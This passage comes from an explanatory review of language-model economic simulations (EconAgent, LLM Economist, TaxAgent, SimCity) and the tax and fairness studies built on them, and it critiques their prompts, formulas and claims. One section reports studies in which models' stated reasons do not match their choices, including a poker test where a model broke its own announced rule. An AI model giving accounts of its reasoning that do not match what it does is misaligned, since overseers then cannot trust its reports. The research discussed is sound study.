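If the result is below zero, the rate is zero. With inflation of 5 percent and unemployment of 8 percent, the rate is 3 + 1.5 − 2, or 2.5 percent. This rule responds much less to inflation than Taylor's original, in which each extra point of inflation adds 1.5 points to the interest rate, so the inflation-adjusted rate rises. In EconAgent each extra point adds only half a point, so the inflation-adjusted rate falls.

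The weakness matters less than it would in a real economy, because nobody in EconAgent can borrow. Interest only increases savings, once a year. Li and colleagues found that households were more willing to spend when the rate rose, because their savings earned more. A central bank that raised rates to cool spending would probably increase it instead.

### An economy without employers

EconAgent has no firms, so no employer pays Maria's $4,200 and no shop receives her $3,000. Wages add money to the economy and purchases remove it. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) point out that EconAgent does not conserve money from one transaction to the next. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, they built a simulated Nepalese town in which every rupee is accounted for. A researcher can use EconAgent to see whether households spend more after a tax cut, but not to see whose income that spending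 becomes.

EconAgent has no employers, so nobody can lose a job. Everyone who wants to work does so at the going wage. Each household gives its probability of working, and a random draw decides whether it works that month. The unemployment rate is the share of household-months in which the draw came up "not working", so if every household answered 0.92, unemployment would average 8 percent. Official US statistics count people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and have recently looked for it. Most of EconAgent's unemployed would not meet that definition, because they chose to stay at home.

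The prompts nevertheless describe not working as a misfortune. If Maria's 4 percent chance of not working comes up, her next prompt includes the words "you became unemployed and had no income", followed by a job offer at a randomly drawn wage. Li and colleagues say that this wording helps the agent recognise the risks of unemployment and makes it more inclined to work. Some of the simulated willingness to work therefore comes from the researchers' choice of words. The random offers also mean that someone in one of the worst-paid jobs could gain by not working for a month, since almost any new offer would pay more.

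In EconAgent, a recession can't start with firms selling less and then laying people off, as most recessions do. Later simulations such as *SimCity* (2025) add language-model firms, a central bank and a government.

### What happened in the simulations

After the third year, inflation in EconAgent mostly stayed between −5 and 5 percent. This means supply and demand were rarely far apart for long, since under the price formula an imbalance of about 0.08 in the same direction every month would produce 5 percent inflation in a year. Unemployment mostly ranged from 2 to 12 percent. Li and colleagues got similar results in five repeated runs and with 300 households instead of 100. They also report that the economy showed the Phillips curve and Okun's law, although how much that proves is disputed.

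The rule-based households did much worse, with inflation that sometimes passed 20 percent. One set followed a rule based on Lengnick's model, another a rule based on the CATS model, and a third mixed the two. These models behaved reasonably in their own settings, but their original work rules depend on firms. Li and colleagues therefore had to substitute a rule in which willingness to work rises with the wage and falls with savings and the interest rate, so the comparison is between EconAgent and parts of the older models. The team did try several settings for the rules and reported the ones that gave the most reasonable results, while the language model got no such tuning.

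The team also retrained the AI Economist's agents in this economy, and about 46 percent of them were unemployed. These agents, too, were not designed for this economy. Instead of deciding how much effort to make, they had to choose between 168 hours of work a month and none. Li and colleagues also gave them a new score, which rises with savings multiplied by consumption and falls by a fixed amount for each month of work. The researchers set that amount, and it helps determine how many agents stay at home. An agent that dislikes work, has savings and gets an equal share of everyone's taxes may do best by working about half the time. These agents don't resemble Americans, but their high unemployment doesn't mean they chose badly.

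Part of EconAgent's stability may come from habit. Li and colleagues found that households tended to keep spending the same share of their money unless something like their savings changed, and compared this to the human preference for leaving things as they are. The households may also repeat their choices because the model's input each month includes the previous month's answer, which is easy to copy.

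The team analyzed each household's 240 monthly decisions separately to find out what influenced them. Savings had a statistically significant effect on spending in all 100 households, and the previous month's spending did in 73. Tax paid significantly affected willingness to work in 60 households, and the government payment did in 65. Chance alone would produce a significant result in about five households for each factor. Most of the effects were in a plausible direction. Households spent a smaller share of their money as their savings grew, and most were more willing to work when the wage was higher.

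The response to government payments is less plausible. Households that had received more were more willing to work, while standard economic theory predicts that unconditional payments make people work a little less. The analysis may be misleading here, because taxes, payments, wages and savings all move together over the 20 years, and a regression may not be able to separate their effects. A researcher could run a cleaner test by changing one number in Maria's prompt, keeping everything else the same and asking the model again, which is impossible with a real household.

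### Removing memory and adding a pandemic

Researchers also study what drives an agent by removing parts of it. Li and colleagues tested EconAgent without the perception module and without reflection, and others have since run similar tests on memory, with conflicting results. In *EconAI*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) extended EconAgent's economy with machinery and buildings, a longer memory and an index of each household's confidence. When they removed the record of past events, unemployment swung sharply over a ten-year run. Regmi and colleagues removed memory from the agents in their town and detected no change in any outcome.

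The two results may both be right. The town's runs in this comparison lasted only two simulated weeks, so the agents had little to remember, and a test with only six random starting points per condition could have missed a modest effect. Liu and colleagues simulated years, so the past is more relevant to their agents' decisions. But *EconAI* also feeds the confidence index into a formula that raises or lowers the model's answers about work and spending, so a hand-written rule partly determines how its households behave.

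The choice of language model has a clearer effect. When Regmi and colleagues switched models, every outcome they measured changed. Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) reran EconAgent with several newer models in *Shachi*, a toolkit from the Japanese company Sakana AI. The overall patterns held, but unemployment was consistently higher with GPT-4.1 Nano and growth was much faster with GPT-4.1. Unemployment in this economy means declining to work, so its level depends directly on how readily the simulated households accept jobs under each model.

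Li and colleagues also tested an outside shock by writing the COVID-19 pandemic into the prompts. Liu and colleagues repeated the test in *EconAI*. From March 2020 on, they included that month's declaration of a national emergency in every household's prompt, and changed nothing else. Unemployment jumped in early 2020, fell partway back, and stayed higher through 2021 than in a run without the announcement. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that a few words in a prompt can produce a shock in a simulated economy, though they don't claim that the numbers are accurate.

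There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. GPT-4o mini, the model behind *EconAI*'s households, learned from text written after the pandemic, including a great deal about job losses in 2020. It may have been repeating what happened instead of working out what households would do, a problem researchers call contamination. The simulation also gets the cause of the rise in unemployment wrong if its households, like EconAgent's, decide for themselves whether to work. Unemployment would then rise because households became less willing to work, whereas in 2020 millions of Americans lost their jobs because restaurants, shops and hotels closed. A planner who used the simulation to compare payments to firms with payments to families would be testing them in a crisis with a different cause.

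### What do the stated reasons prove?

To find out why households spent less when unemployment was high, Li and colleagues picked one household at random, gave the model that household's conversations from the year with the highest unemployment, and asked it to explain its choices. The model replied, as the household, that falling wages had reduced its expected income, so it needed to be cautious and keep savings for unforeseen events.

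This is a sensible answer, but the model wrote it after the decisions by reading a record of them, as a well-informed stranger could have done. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wenshuo Wang, 2026) separates predicting a choice, giving a plausible reason for it and explaining it. A program that predicts choices well could be paired with another that writes convincing stories about them, and the pair would seem to explain people's decisions without doing so. Wang argues that a claim to explain needs evidence that could tell a real explanation from a plausible story, for example by changing the supposed cause. In Maria's case, a researcher could delete the line about falling wages and ask again. If she still spends 40 percent, falling wages were not the reason.

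The reasoning that a model writes before it answers is better evidence, though still imperfect. Yufeng Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested this with poker, where a program can calculate a reasonable move for comparison. The agents almost always made the move they had announced, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from it in only 0.7 percent of cases. But the announced move did not always follow from the reasoning. In one version, the model had to write down its chance of winning, the cost of staying in the hand, its decision rule and then its decision, and it broke its own rule in 218 of 1,928 decisions. In one hand, it put its chance of winning at 42 percent, well above the level at which its rule required a raise, but called instead because its hand seemed marginal.

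All but one of those 218 errors were on the cautious side. Instructing the model to apply the rule mechanically cut the error rate from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of decisions, so some of the caution depended on the prompt. Poker is very different from household budgeting, and DeepSeek-Reasoner, another model in the test, broke its own rule less often. But if a model has a similar leaning when it handles money, it could write good reasons to spend and then save anyway. Such errors might partly cancel out in a varied population, but they would add up in EconAgent, where one model makes the decisions for all 100 households.

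Even an accurate account of the model's reasoning might not describe how real people reason. Two households might both save $500 this month, one because it fears a layoff and the other because it wants a car. They look identical in the data, but a more generous unemployment benefit would change the behaviour of the first and probably not the second. *What People Almost Did* therefore treats a simulated person's reasoning as a hypothesis about how people decide, which researchers still have to test. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) ran one such test using people's opinions of a sunscreen concept. The reasons real people gave helped predict their answers, but the reasons language models gave on their behalf did not reliably relate to answers in the same way.

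Stated reasons are still useful to someone running a simulation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked human and AI judges to guess how a model would answer a follow-up question, with and without seeing its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations improved accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker AI judge and about 15 for a stronger one, and they helped people too. Explanations written after the answer helped about as much as step-by-step reasoning. Reading Maria's reasons might therefore help a researcher predict what she will do when the tax changes again, and notice if she has misread a tax cut as a tax rise.

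## Can a language model set taxes well?

EconAgent's households paid the 2018 US federal income tax for all 20 simulated years, and no agent could change it. Later projects gave a language model the government's job as well. In the most detailed of them, *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) at Princeton University built an economy in which language models play both the workers and the planner.

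Like the AI Economist, the project uses two-level learning, but it doesn't train a neural network. Both levels use Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta whose roughly 8 billion parameters stay fixed throughout. The agents improve only through in-context learning, meaning that their prompts contain a record of what they tried before and how well it worked.

### One tax year

The economy has 100 workers. The team drew their fixed skills from a curve fitted to incomes in the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey. Each worker also has a persona, such as a 38-year-old nurse who supports moderately higher taxes if they improve access to healthcare, but worries about take-home pay.

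At the start of a tax year, the planner's prompt shows the recent welfare scores, the best tax schedules so far, and how incomes and utilities are spread across the workers. The planner replies with a change to the marginal rate in each of the seven US federal brackets. The program limits each change to 20 percentage points, so a rate of 22 percent can move anywhere between 2 and 42 percent.

The workers then have 128 steps to respond. At each step, every worker chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. If the nurse earns $40 an hour and works 40 hours, the program records an income of $1,600, deducts the tax, adds an equal share of the tax revenue and calculates the nurse's utility. If the nurse tries 35 hours next and utility falls, the following prompt will include the words "Decreasing labor decreased utility" and a statement that the hours are too low. After 128 steps, the program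 adds the year's welfare score to the planner's record and the next tax year begins. A standard run lasts 3,000 steps, so the planner sets taxes about 23 times.

The hints in the workers' prompts account for much of their behaviour. A worker that follows them moves step by step towards the best hours for its utility formula, which a few lines of ordinary code could also do. EconAgent's households had no formula to maximise, so their choices, good or bad, reveal more about the language model.

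### When is a worker satisfied?

The team ran two versions of the economy. In the first, utility follows a standard formula that economists call isoelastic:

utility = (c^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η) − ψ × l^δ

Here c is income after tax, including the worker's share of the revenue, and l is hours worked. The number η sets how quickly extra money loses its value, and ψ and δ set how unpleasant long hours are. The AI Economist's workers valued money by the same formula, with η = 0.23. A worker's persona doesn't affect its utility in this version.

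In the second version, which the team calls "bounded", the language model also judges whether the persona would be satisfied with its taxes. If not, the program subtracts a penalty:

utility = isoelastic utility − φ × (1 − s)

The flag s is 1 for a satisfied worker and 0 for a dissatisfied one. The team set the penalty φ so that being one tax bracket away from what the persona wants would halve utility. In one example, the persona is an entrepreneur who earns about $180,000 and regards higher taxes as a punishment for success. The model rated the entrepreneur "satisfied", reasoning that the entrepreneur kept 68 cents of the next dollar, above a target of 65, and paid about 22 percent of income overall, below a limit of 25. The target and the limit aren't in the persona's description, so they seem to be a language model's guess at what an entrepreneur would accept.

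This penalty matters a great deal for the results. If dissatisfaction halves utility, a worker who becomes satisfied doubles its utility without earning another dollar. In the example Karten and colleagues plot, the worker starts about 30,000 units of utility below the isoelastic level, and the planner's later schedules close almost all of that gap. So the planner partly learned to please characters as Llama plays them. It is unclear how much of the total gain came from this and how much from better incentives or redistribution.

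### How much does the planner learn from its prompt?

The team measured the planner's success as a percentage of the welfare at the Stackelberg equilibrium. They do not explain how they calculated that optimum.

The planner reached 62.3 percent of it with tax years of 8 steps, 64.9 percent with 16, 84.9 percent with 64 and 90.0 percent with 128. Doubling the year to 256 steps added nothing. Workers took up to 120 steps to settle after a tax change, so in a short year the planner judged its rates before workers had finished responding. Zheng and colleagues had the same problem with half-trained networks. The runs with longer years also had more steps in total, but the planner had between 23 and 47 turns in each, and the run with 64-step years beat the one with 8-step years despite having fewer turns. The improvement therefore probably came from giving workers more time to respond.

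The wording of the planner's instructions mattered almost as much. One sentence told it to try a range of tax rates (explore), and another told it to settle on the best schedule it had found (exploit). The planner reached 84.9 percent of the optimum with both sentences, 77.9 percent without the first, and 63.0 percent without the second, when it kept experimenting after it had found good rates. It therefore looks more like a search procedure that depends on its operator's advice than an economist working out how people will respond.

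The optimal tax rates are known in one case, an economy with two workers and two tax brackets. *Simulating Tax Policy* (Kleiner, 2025), an undergraduate thesis by a member of the team, found them by trying all 14,641 (11^4) combinations of rates and hours in steps of 10. With 100 workers and three brackets there would be 11^103 combinations, too many for any computer to try. The optimum was a rate of 100 percent in the lower bracket and 0 in the upper one, with both workers working 60 hours. Llama came close when it played all three roles, though the workers often chose 65 hours. The 100 percent rate can be optimal here because each worker gets half of all the revenue back, but no government would tax people's first dollars at that rate.

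### Did the planner beat the Saez formula?

The planner's taxes scored lower than the Saez schedule in both the bounded and isoelastic economies, although Karten and colleagues write in their abstract that the planner's taxes improve welfare "relative to Saez solutions". In the bounded economy, which had seven brackets, the planner's schedule scored 93 percent higher than the 2024 US federal rates and the Saez schedule scored 114 percent higher, which puts the Saez schedule about 11 percent above the planner's. In the isoelastic economy, which had three brackets, the planner set lower rates throughout, so people worked more but the government redistributed less. Across the two cases, Karten and colleagues put the planner within 10 to 35 percent of the Saez result.

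The Saez schedules had an advantage, however, because the researchers started from the planner's own solution. In the three-bracket case, they made small changes to the planner's rates, measured how incomes responded, and put the resulting elasticities into the formula. In the seven-bracket case they could not estimate a single elasticity, so they tried a grid of nearby tax schedules and kept the best. The seven-bracket "Saez" schedule therefore came from a local search around the planner's solution, and was unlikely to end up worse. The results suggest that the planner found a good area and a more careful search nearby found something better. Neither result shows how the planner would compare with a Saez schedule that an economist had worked out independently.

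Kleiner's thesis came closer to that comparison and got the opposite result. It used three brackets and workers whose utility was income after tax minus the cost of effort. The learned taxes beat the Saez schedule both with US incomes and with evenly spread skills. With US incomes, the Saez schedule put very high rates on low and middle earners and a very low rate on top earners, while the learned schedule taxed top earners much more heavily. The claim in the paper's abstract fits Kleiner's earlier results better than the paper's own results. As in the AI Economist, whether learned taxes beat the Saez schedule can depend on which version of the Saez formula researchers choose as a benchmark.

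### What does a 93 percent gain mean?

The percentages also depend on how the team added up welfare. To score the planner, the team divided each worker's utility by that worker's pre-tax income and summed the results, a weighting similar to the AI Economist's "utilitarian" one.

Suppose an economy has two people, one earning $20,000 and the other $200,000, and utility is money after tax. With no tax, the score is 20/20 + 200/200, or 2. If a reform moves $10,000 from the richer person to the poorer one without changing what either earns, the score becomes 30/20 + 190/200, or 2.45, a gain of 22.5 percent. If both people count equally, the same reform produces no gain. If they count equally and satisfaction grows with the logarithm of income, the gain is 1.6 percent. So a schedule that scores 93 percent higher than the US system does not make people 93 percent better off in any everyday sense,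 although the scores can still rank schedules for someone who accepts the weights.

Dividing by income before tax also gives a larger weight to workers who choose to work fewer hours. In Kleiner's code, any income below 1 counts as 1, so someone who stays at home and receives $10,000 from the shared revenue adds 10,000 to the score, while someone who earns $50,000 and keeps all of it adds about 1, before subtracting the cost of effort. A planner could get an enormous score by inducing a single person to stop working. Karten and colleagues found that incomes before tax stayed stable, so their planner does not seem to have done this, but a better optimiser might.

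### Letting the workers vote

In another version of the LLM Economist, workers elect the planner at the end of every tax year, and candidates write platforms to win votes. One candidate promised a rate of 18 percent on incomes between $47,000 and $160,000, a payroll tax credit for everyone, and a rise of two percentage points on incomes above $1 million. The model had written what a politician might plausibly promise, but the simulated economy has no payroll tax, so the credit could never take effect. In Kleiner's version, winners were free to ignore their platforms.

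In a run with three workers, two repeatedly elected each other. Their utility stayed around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25 percent lower. Karten and colleagues call this a "tyranny of the masses" and point out that nobody programmed it. But the program has workers pursue their own utility under majority rule, which lets any two of the three outvote the third. The model's training text probably also includes many discussions of majorities exploiting minorities, so the result is weak evidence that simulated voters would reveal anything new about politics.

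With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every tax year. Welfare jumped when an election winner happened to choose a good tax schedule and drifted under poor ones. Karten and colleagues write in their introduction that voting stabilises long-run outcomes and helps with the Lucas critique, but both benefits are hard to see in a run like this. Electing the policymaker does not settle how people will respond to a new policy. Kleiner compared elected and unelected planners and found that no type was consistently best. The unelected planner finished highest with US incomes, while planners elected on platforms generally did best when skills were evenly spread.

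### Planners in EconAgent's economy

Two other projects added a planner to an economy based closely on EconAgent's. *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households for 120 months, using Alibaba's Qwen-turbo model. The planner's prompt contains every household's income and wealth, the past tax rates, recent figures for productivity and equality, and an instruction to set whatever rates the planner considers "best for society".

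The researchers compared the planner with the US federal income tax, a Saez tax and an economy with no tax, and scored each by equality times productivity. For the first 40 months the planner did no better than the US and Saez taxes. After that it pulled ahead and kept its lead. Its equality score settled between 0.6 and 0.75, compared with 0.6 to 0.65 for the US tax. Unemployment under all three taxes was between 2 and 5 percent. The results were similar with Qwen-max and GPT-4o as the planner, although GPT-4o's score slipped after month 100.

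The Saez tax charged poorer households higher rates than richer ones, and Wang and colleagues blame this for its weak long-run score. But the general formula in their appendix is not the one that Saez published. In Saez's formula, G is the weight society gives to people above a certain income. In theirs, G is the share of households below it, so the term 1 − G shrinks as income rises. If taxes did not change anyone's behaviour (an elasticity of zero), their formula would give a rate of 50 percent for the middle household and 0 for the richest, while Saez's would give 100 percent for both as long as G was below 1. If the simulation used the formula in the appendix, the tax that the planner beat was not the Saez tax.

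The productivity measure is also doubtful, because Wang and colleagues define it as households' average wealth in money, without correcting for inflation. Prices rose by about 8 percent a year under the planner, enough to more than double in ten years, and by less under the Saez tax. Some of the planner's apparent productivity may therefore come from higher prices. Inflation can't explain everything, since the economy without taxes had the highest inflation and the worst score.

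Oddly, TaxAgent's simulation had the lowest productivity and more than 10 percent of households out of work when there were no taxes, whereas in the AI Economist taxes reduced output. If TaxAgent's households, like EconAgent's, are more willing to work after larger government payments, redistribution reduces work little or not at all, and the simulation lacks the trade-off between redistribution and work that makes tax policy difficult.

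*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Framework for Dynamic Macroeconomic Modeling Using Large Language Models* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) simulates an economy of 50 agents in which a planner sets tax rates and an inflation target once a year. The planner's prompt includes economic principles such as the Taylor rule, the Phillips curve and the Laffer curve (the idea that tax rates above a certain level bring in less revenue). In the eighth year, the planner has to respond to a natural disaster that sharply cuts how much each worker produces.

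After the disaster, unemployment rose to 20 percent and the equality score fell below 0.5. Five years later, as productivity recovered, unemployment had fallen to 10 percent, inflation had settled around 1 percent and equality was back above 0.5. The economy in EconAgent, where government policies never change, stayed more equal after the disaster but recovered more slowly. The older rule-based models recovered more output, but equality was below 0.5 and inflation swung between −60 and 60 percent. Households trained with the AI Economist's method had 50 percent unemployment.

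Chen and colleagues conclude that the planner makes the economy more stable. Its main advantage is that it balances equality and output, since EconAgent did better on equality and the rule-based models did better on output. The planner's contribution is hard to measure because productivity would have recovered whatever it did. A run with the same households and disaster, but with tax rates frozen in year seven, would isolate the planner's effect.

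### Would people pay?

In all these planners' economies, everyone pays what they owe. Lazebnik and Shami (2025) allowed for evasion in *Investigating Tax Evasion Emergence Using Dual Large Language Model and Deep Reinforcement*. Their government keeps its policies fixed, and the taxpayers decide how much income and sales tax to report. The economy uses American figures, with incomes from $18,980 to $316,100, the federal tax brackets and a sales tax of 6.44 percent. Anyone caught evading pays 75 percent of the unpaid tax plus $100,000.

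Each taxpayer's decision has two stages. First, Meta's Llama 2 suggests how much tax to pay, based on the person's finances, past transactions, the government's policies and a personality made from real Twitter posts. The prompt does not mention evasion. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning then makes the final decision based on that suggestion and the person's willingness to take risks.

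Lazebnik and Shami first checked the method on a single simulated taxpayer in four situations where economic theory makes a prediction. A rational person would pay in full if public services were worth twice the tax, or if they were worth the same as the tax and an audit was certain. In these two situations, the simulated taxpayer evaded only about 0.2 percent. In the other two, paying and evading were equally attractive, and the taxpayer evaded about half. The last two situations don't really test the method, because theory allows any amount of evasion there and an agent that decided by tossing a coin would also evade half.

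Next they tested personality, with no audits and public services worth exactly what they cost. Taxpayers with law-abiding posts evaded at least once in 0.9 percent of 1,000 runs, those with random real posts in 3.3 percent, and those with law-breaking posts in 98.4 percent. The last figure is less striking because Lazebnik and Shami made that personality by asking GPT-4o mini for posts by a law-breaker "with an emphasis on tax evasion", so the taxpayer had already read 20 posts encouraging evasion. The 3.3 percent is the best evidence that evasion can emerge without a hint, but it is small and hard to reconcile with the earlier check, where a taxpayer in the same situation evaded half of its tax on average.

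### Whose values does the planner apply?

The LLM Economist's planner maximises a formula that critics can read and reject. TaxAgent leaves the model to judge what is best for society, so its taxes may depend on whatever values the model picked up in training. Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage and describe the model as a "superposition of social consciousness". But this would be reassuring only if models had stable values that matched the public's.

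*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) measures how models trade efficiency against equality. The model works for a company and assigns workers to jobs over 30 rounds. Some workers are more productive than others, and some jobs are bigger. The model has to raise revenue and keep the workers' total pay similar, but it is not told which matters more. A score of 1 means that it put all the weight on revenue, and 0 means all the weight was on equal pay. GPT-4o scored 0.07, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.16 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.33, so all three leaned towards equality.

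A low score could mean that a model is bad at raising revenue. To check, Fish and colleagues also asked each model to pursue one goal at a time. GPT-4o and Claude did this well, with reliability scores of 0.92 and 0.95, which suggests their leaning reflected a preference more than a lack of ability. Gemini scored 0.71, so its result is less certain. GPT-4o behaved almost the same when asked to balance the two goals as when told to pursue only equality.

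A larger test a few months later, *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), suggested the opposite. It had 20 models, including GPT-5, hand out tasks to 12 smaller AI models of differing ability. Receiving a task counts as a benefit, like a shift of paid work. The score is the product of equality, based on how evenly the tasks are spread, and efficiency, the number of correct answers per unit of cost. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models favour efficiency and accept severe inequality.

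The models were also not very efficient. A simple rule that always picked the best performers scored 122 on efficiency, while the best model scored 69. GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, came last of the 20 models, with an equality score of 0.42 and an efficiency score of 44. A rule that gave each task to whoever had received the fewest scored 0.96 on equality and 39 on efficiency, and beat every model overall. Handing out tasks at random beat 15 of the 20. The models saw only the last three turns, which made it difficult to keep track of who had received what. Some of the inequality probably reflects this difficulty, and the test cannot separate it from the models' values as cleanly as *EconEvals* does.

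Both tests included GPT-4o, but in different versions. It favored equality almost exclusively when assigning a company's workers, yet it distributed tasks among AI models much less evenly than random assignment would have. Shi and colleagues also found that threats or temptations in the prompt made models fairer and less efficient, while limiting the length of their answers made them less fair and more efficient. A model's preference between equality and efficiency seems to depend heavily on how someone describes the problem, so a planner told to do what is "best for society" might set different taxes if its operator reworded the rest of the prompt. Neither test included models released in 2026, which may be more consistent.

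Simple rules are also useful baselines for language-model planners outside taxation. *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity in Physically-Constrained Peer-to-Peer Energy* (2026) describes a language-model policymaker in a simulated market where households trade energy. Compared with no policy, it cut daily costs by €27.70 and reduced inequality in households' energy burden by 0.046 on the Gini index. Compared with a carefully tuned rule, it cut daily costs by €15.40 and inequality by 0.025, but with only five runs the difference in inequality could be due to chance.

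## What changes when firms, central banks and financial markets are added?

EconAgent's households cannot lose a job or take out a loan, and nobody receives the money they spend. *SimCity* (2025, revised 2026) adds employers, lenders and shareholders. It simulates a city of up to 1,000 households, along with firms, a government and a central bank. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini controls the households, the firms and the government. The team puts the cost of a full run at about $180, compared with about $30 for EconAgent.

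### How the city works

Each step represents one month. Newcomers move in for the first 36 months, and the population stays fixed for the next 144. The team uses the first phase to study how a city grows and the second to study the economy in steadier conditions. During the growth phase, output rose for about 15 months, then fluctuated for more than ten months before settling.

The city has three markets. In the labour market, firms advertise positions that require particular skills, such as cooking or management, and households with more of those skills are more likely to get an offer. Firms can change wages and dismiss staff, and workers can resign. In the goods market, households buy 44 products from firms, and firms buy materials from each other. In the financial market, the central bank takes deposits and lends directly to households, firms and the government. Borrowers pay the deposit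 rate plus a fixed margin, which is two percentage points in the team's examples.

Every firm starts from one of 44 templates, one for each product. The team built them from tables published by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that record how much each industry buys from every other. A template lists the firm's main materials and the jobs it offers, which a language model proposed. The firm's output then depends on a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

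output = A × L^(1 − α) × K^α

Here L is labour (adjusted for how well workers' skills fit their jobs), K is machinery and buildings, and A is general productivity. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output depends on K. If α is 0.3, a firm that doubles its staff raises output by 62 percent (2^0.7 = 1.62), and one that doubles its staff, machinery and buildings doubles its output.

Households pay savings into an investment pool that funds new firms. Once the pool holds enough money, GPT-4, which can read images, looks at a map of the city and chooses a template and a site for a firm. Investors get shares in proportion to what they paid in, and the firm pays them dividends. The team reports that homes gathered near the centre and factories at the edge "without additional prompts". But the sample prompt in the appendix includes instructions to build factories together and away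 from homes, so the pattern comes partly from the prompt.

The government collects an income tax with brackets and a tax on firms that the team calls a value-added tax. The city's formula taxes profit, so it works more like a corporation tax. A real value-added tax falls on a firm's sales minus the cost of its materials, so it also covers wages. The government can spend the tax revenue on public buildings, pay it out equally to all households or save it.

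### What the model decides and what formulas decide

Formulas handle production, trade, taxes and dividends. At the end of the month the agents read a report on their situation and reply with commands such as "adjust_price" or "find_job", which the program checks and carries out.

| | Chosen by a language model | Set by formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Households | Share of income for each product, job, home, saving, borrowing | Skills, minimum purchases of essentials, chance of a job offer |
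| Firms | Prices, wages, hiring and firing, investment, dividends | Output, bankruptcy |
| Government | Tax rates, payments to households, public investment | Tax that each household and firm owes |
| Investment pool | Type and site of each new firm | Each investor's shares |
| Central bank | Apparently nothing | Interest rate |

The team lists the central bank among its language-model agents, but the interest rate follows a Taylor rule, and the appendix has sample prompts for every role except the central bank. Each new rate is 80 percent of the old one plus 20 percent of the rate the rule gives. If the rate is 4 percent and the rule gives 9, the bank sets 5. The team added this smoothing because the rate otherwise jumped after small shocks.

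After three such changes, the rate has moved about halfway to the rule's recommendation. The paper describes one change a year, so this would take three years, too slow to help in most recessions. However, a sample report shows the deposit rate falling from 4.28 to 3.94 percent between October and November, which suggests monthly changes. Either way, a rule sets the rate, so the simulation can't show how a language model would run a central bank.

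In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) put a small language model in charge of policy inside six equilibrium models of the kind central banks use. Each turn, the language model picks a policy lever and how far to move it, and the simulator calculates the next period. The main results tables are still marked "TBD", but the paper reports a problem found by choosing policies by hand. In a simulated recession, a cut raised the loss from 216 to 248, a worse score, because the score covered only a short period and the benefits of a cut arrive late. A model trained on that score could learn that doing nothing is best.

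Trained central banks that don't use language have produced more results. Rawat describes work by Hinterlang and Taenzer (2024), who used reinforcement learning to find an interest-rate rule for a model of the US economy estimated from 1987 to 2007 data. The rule cut the loss, a measure of how far the economy strays from the bank's goals, by more than 35 percent compared with common Taylor-style rules. It also kept inflation and output steadier in eleven other economic models. Those tests matter because a rule trained on one set of past data is exposed to the Lucas critique, though the other models could share the same mistakes.

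### Following a price rise around the city

Some of the sample prompts in the *SimCity* appendix come from a run in which food producers suddenly become half as productive. Readers can use the prompts to follow a price rise from a firm to a household and back.

When food runs short, the producer's monthly report includes the size of the shortage, and the prompt includes advice to raise the price of a product in short supply. In a similar case, a construction firm responded to a shortage by setting its price at 2,000, adding two positions and borrowing 30,000.

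The next month, households read that food and drink cost 20 percent more than the average price over the past year. Households budget in shares of income, so a household that keeps the same shares buys about 17 percent less food. The formula for essentials limits how far purchases can fall. The language model can also change the shares, and the prompt includes advice to cut luxuries when income falls. In one example, an unemployed 54-year-old named David sets aside 8 percent of income for food and drink and 5 percent for health care, and applies for a job.

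Households that spend more on food have less for everything else. Other firms then read in their prompts that they have unsold stock, along with a suggestion to cut prices. They may also cut wages or dismiss workers, which leaves households with less to spend on food and other things the following month. The food producer eventually sells less and has a reason to lower its price again.

A formula raises the interest rate when inflation rises. Households and firms are prompted to save if the interest rate exceeds the return on investment, so a rate rise should reduce investment. The government's response comes from the language model and can be erratic. In the sample reply, the government cut taxes on income and on firms, and ordered an investment of 500,000 with a balance of 879, without requesting a loan for the difference.

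The researchers' advice in the prompts strongly influences how the agents behave. The language model mainly determines how far and how fast each agent reacts, and its reactions are sometimes absurd. The researchers warn that a firm might change a price by several orders of magnitude, so they use simple checks to block such decisions.

Credit is the least realistic part of the loop. David, a simulated person, has no job and 1,879 in the bank, but can borrow up to 243,757. A school with a loan two months overdue can borrow almost 2 million more. Real banks stop lending to such customers, which is one way a downturn gets worse.

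### The shock experiments

At the start of year 15, the team changed the prices of 7 randomly chosen goods by 50 percent, upwards in one run and downwards in another, and simulated the city for six more years. In both runs, prices gradually returned to their long-run averages. The team interprets the delay as a sign of price stickiness, the tendency of firms to change prices slowly. The return itself is to be expected, because nothing else had changed and the prompts advise firms to raise prices in a shortage and lower them in a surplus. A comparison with hand-written pricing rules like Lengnick's would show whether the language model contributes anything to this result.

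The second experiment simulated automation. Partway through a run, the team changed jobs that required physical labour to require information technology skills instead. An income gap opened between people strong in each skill and kept widening as the economy grew. But households keep the skills they start with and have no command for training, although the language model suggested that David invest in his skills. Real workers can retrain, and students can choose different courses, so the simulation probably overstates how long the gap would last.

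The team states that it has not calibrated the simulation to real data and that the results are not predictions. Some starting conditions are realistic, including ages from the US census and cash holdings based on American incomes, but every good starts at a price of 50. In the sample report from the run with the food shock, unemployment is between 24 and 33 percent and the income Gini index is above 0.8, compared with about 0.4 in the United States. In another sample, 132 people are homeless while 532 homes stand empty. These samples may not be typical, but the city's percentages should not be read as estimates for a real city. The team gives more weight to its checklist of familiar economic patterns.

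### An AI assistant that designs the experiments

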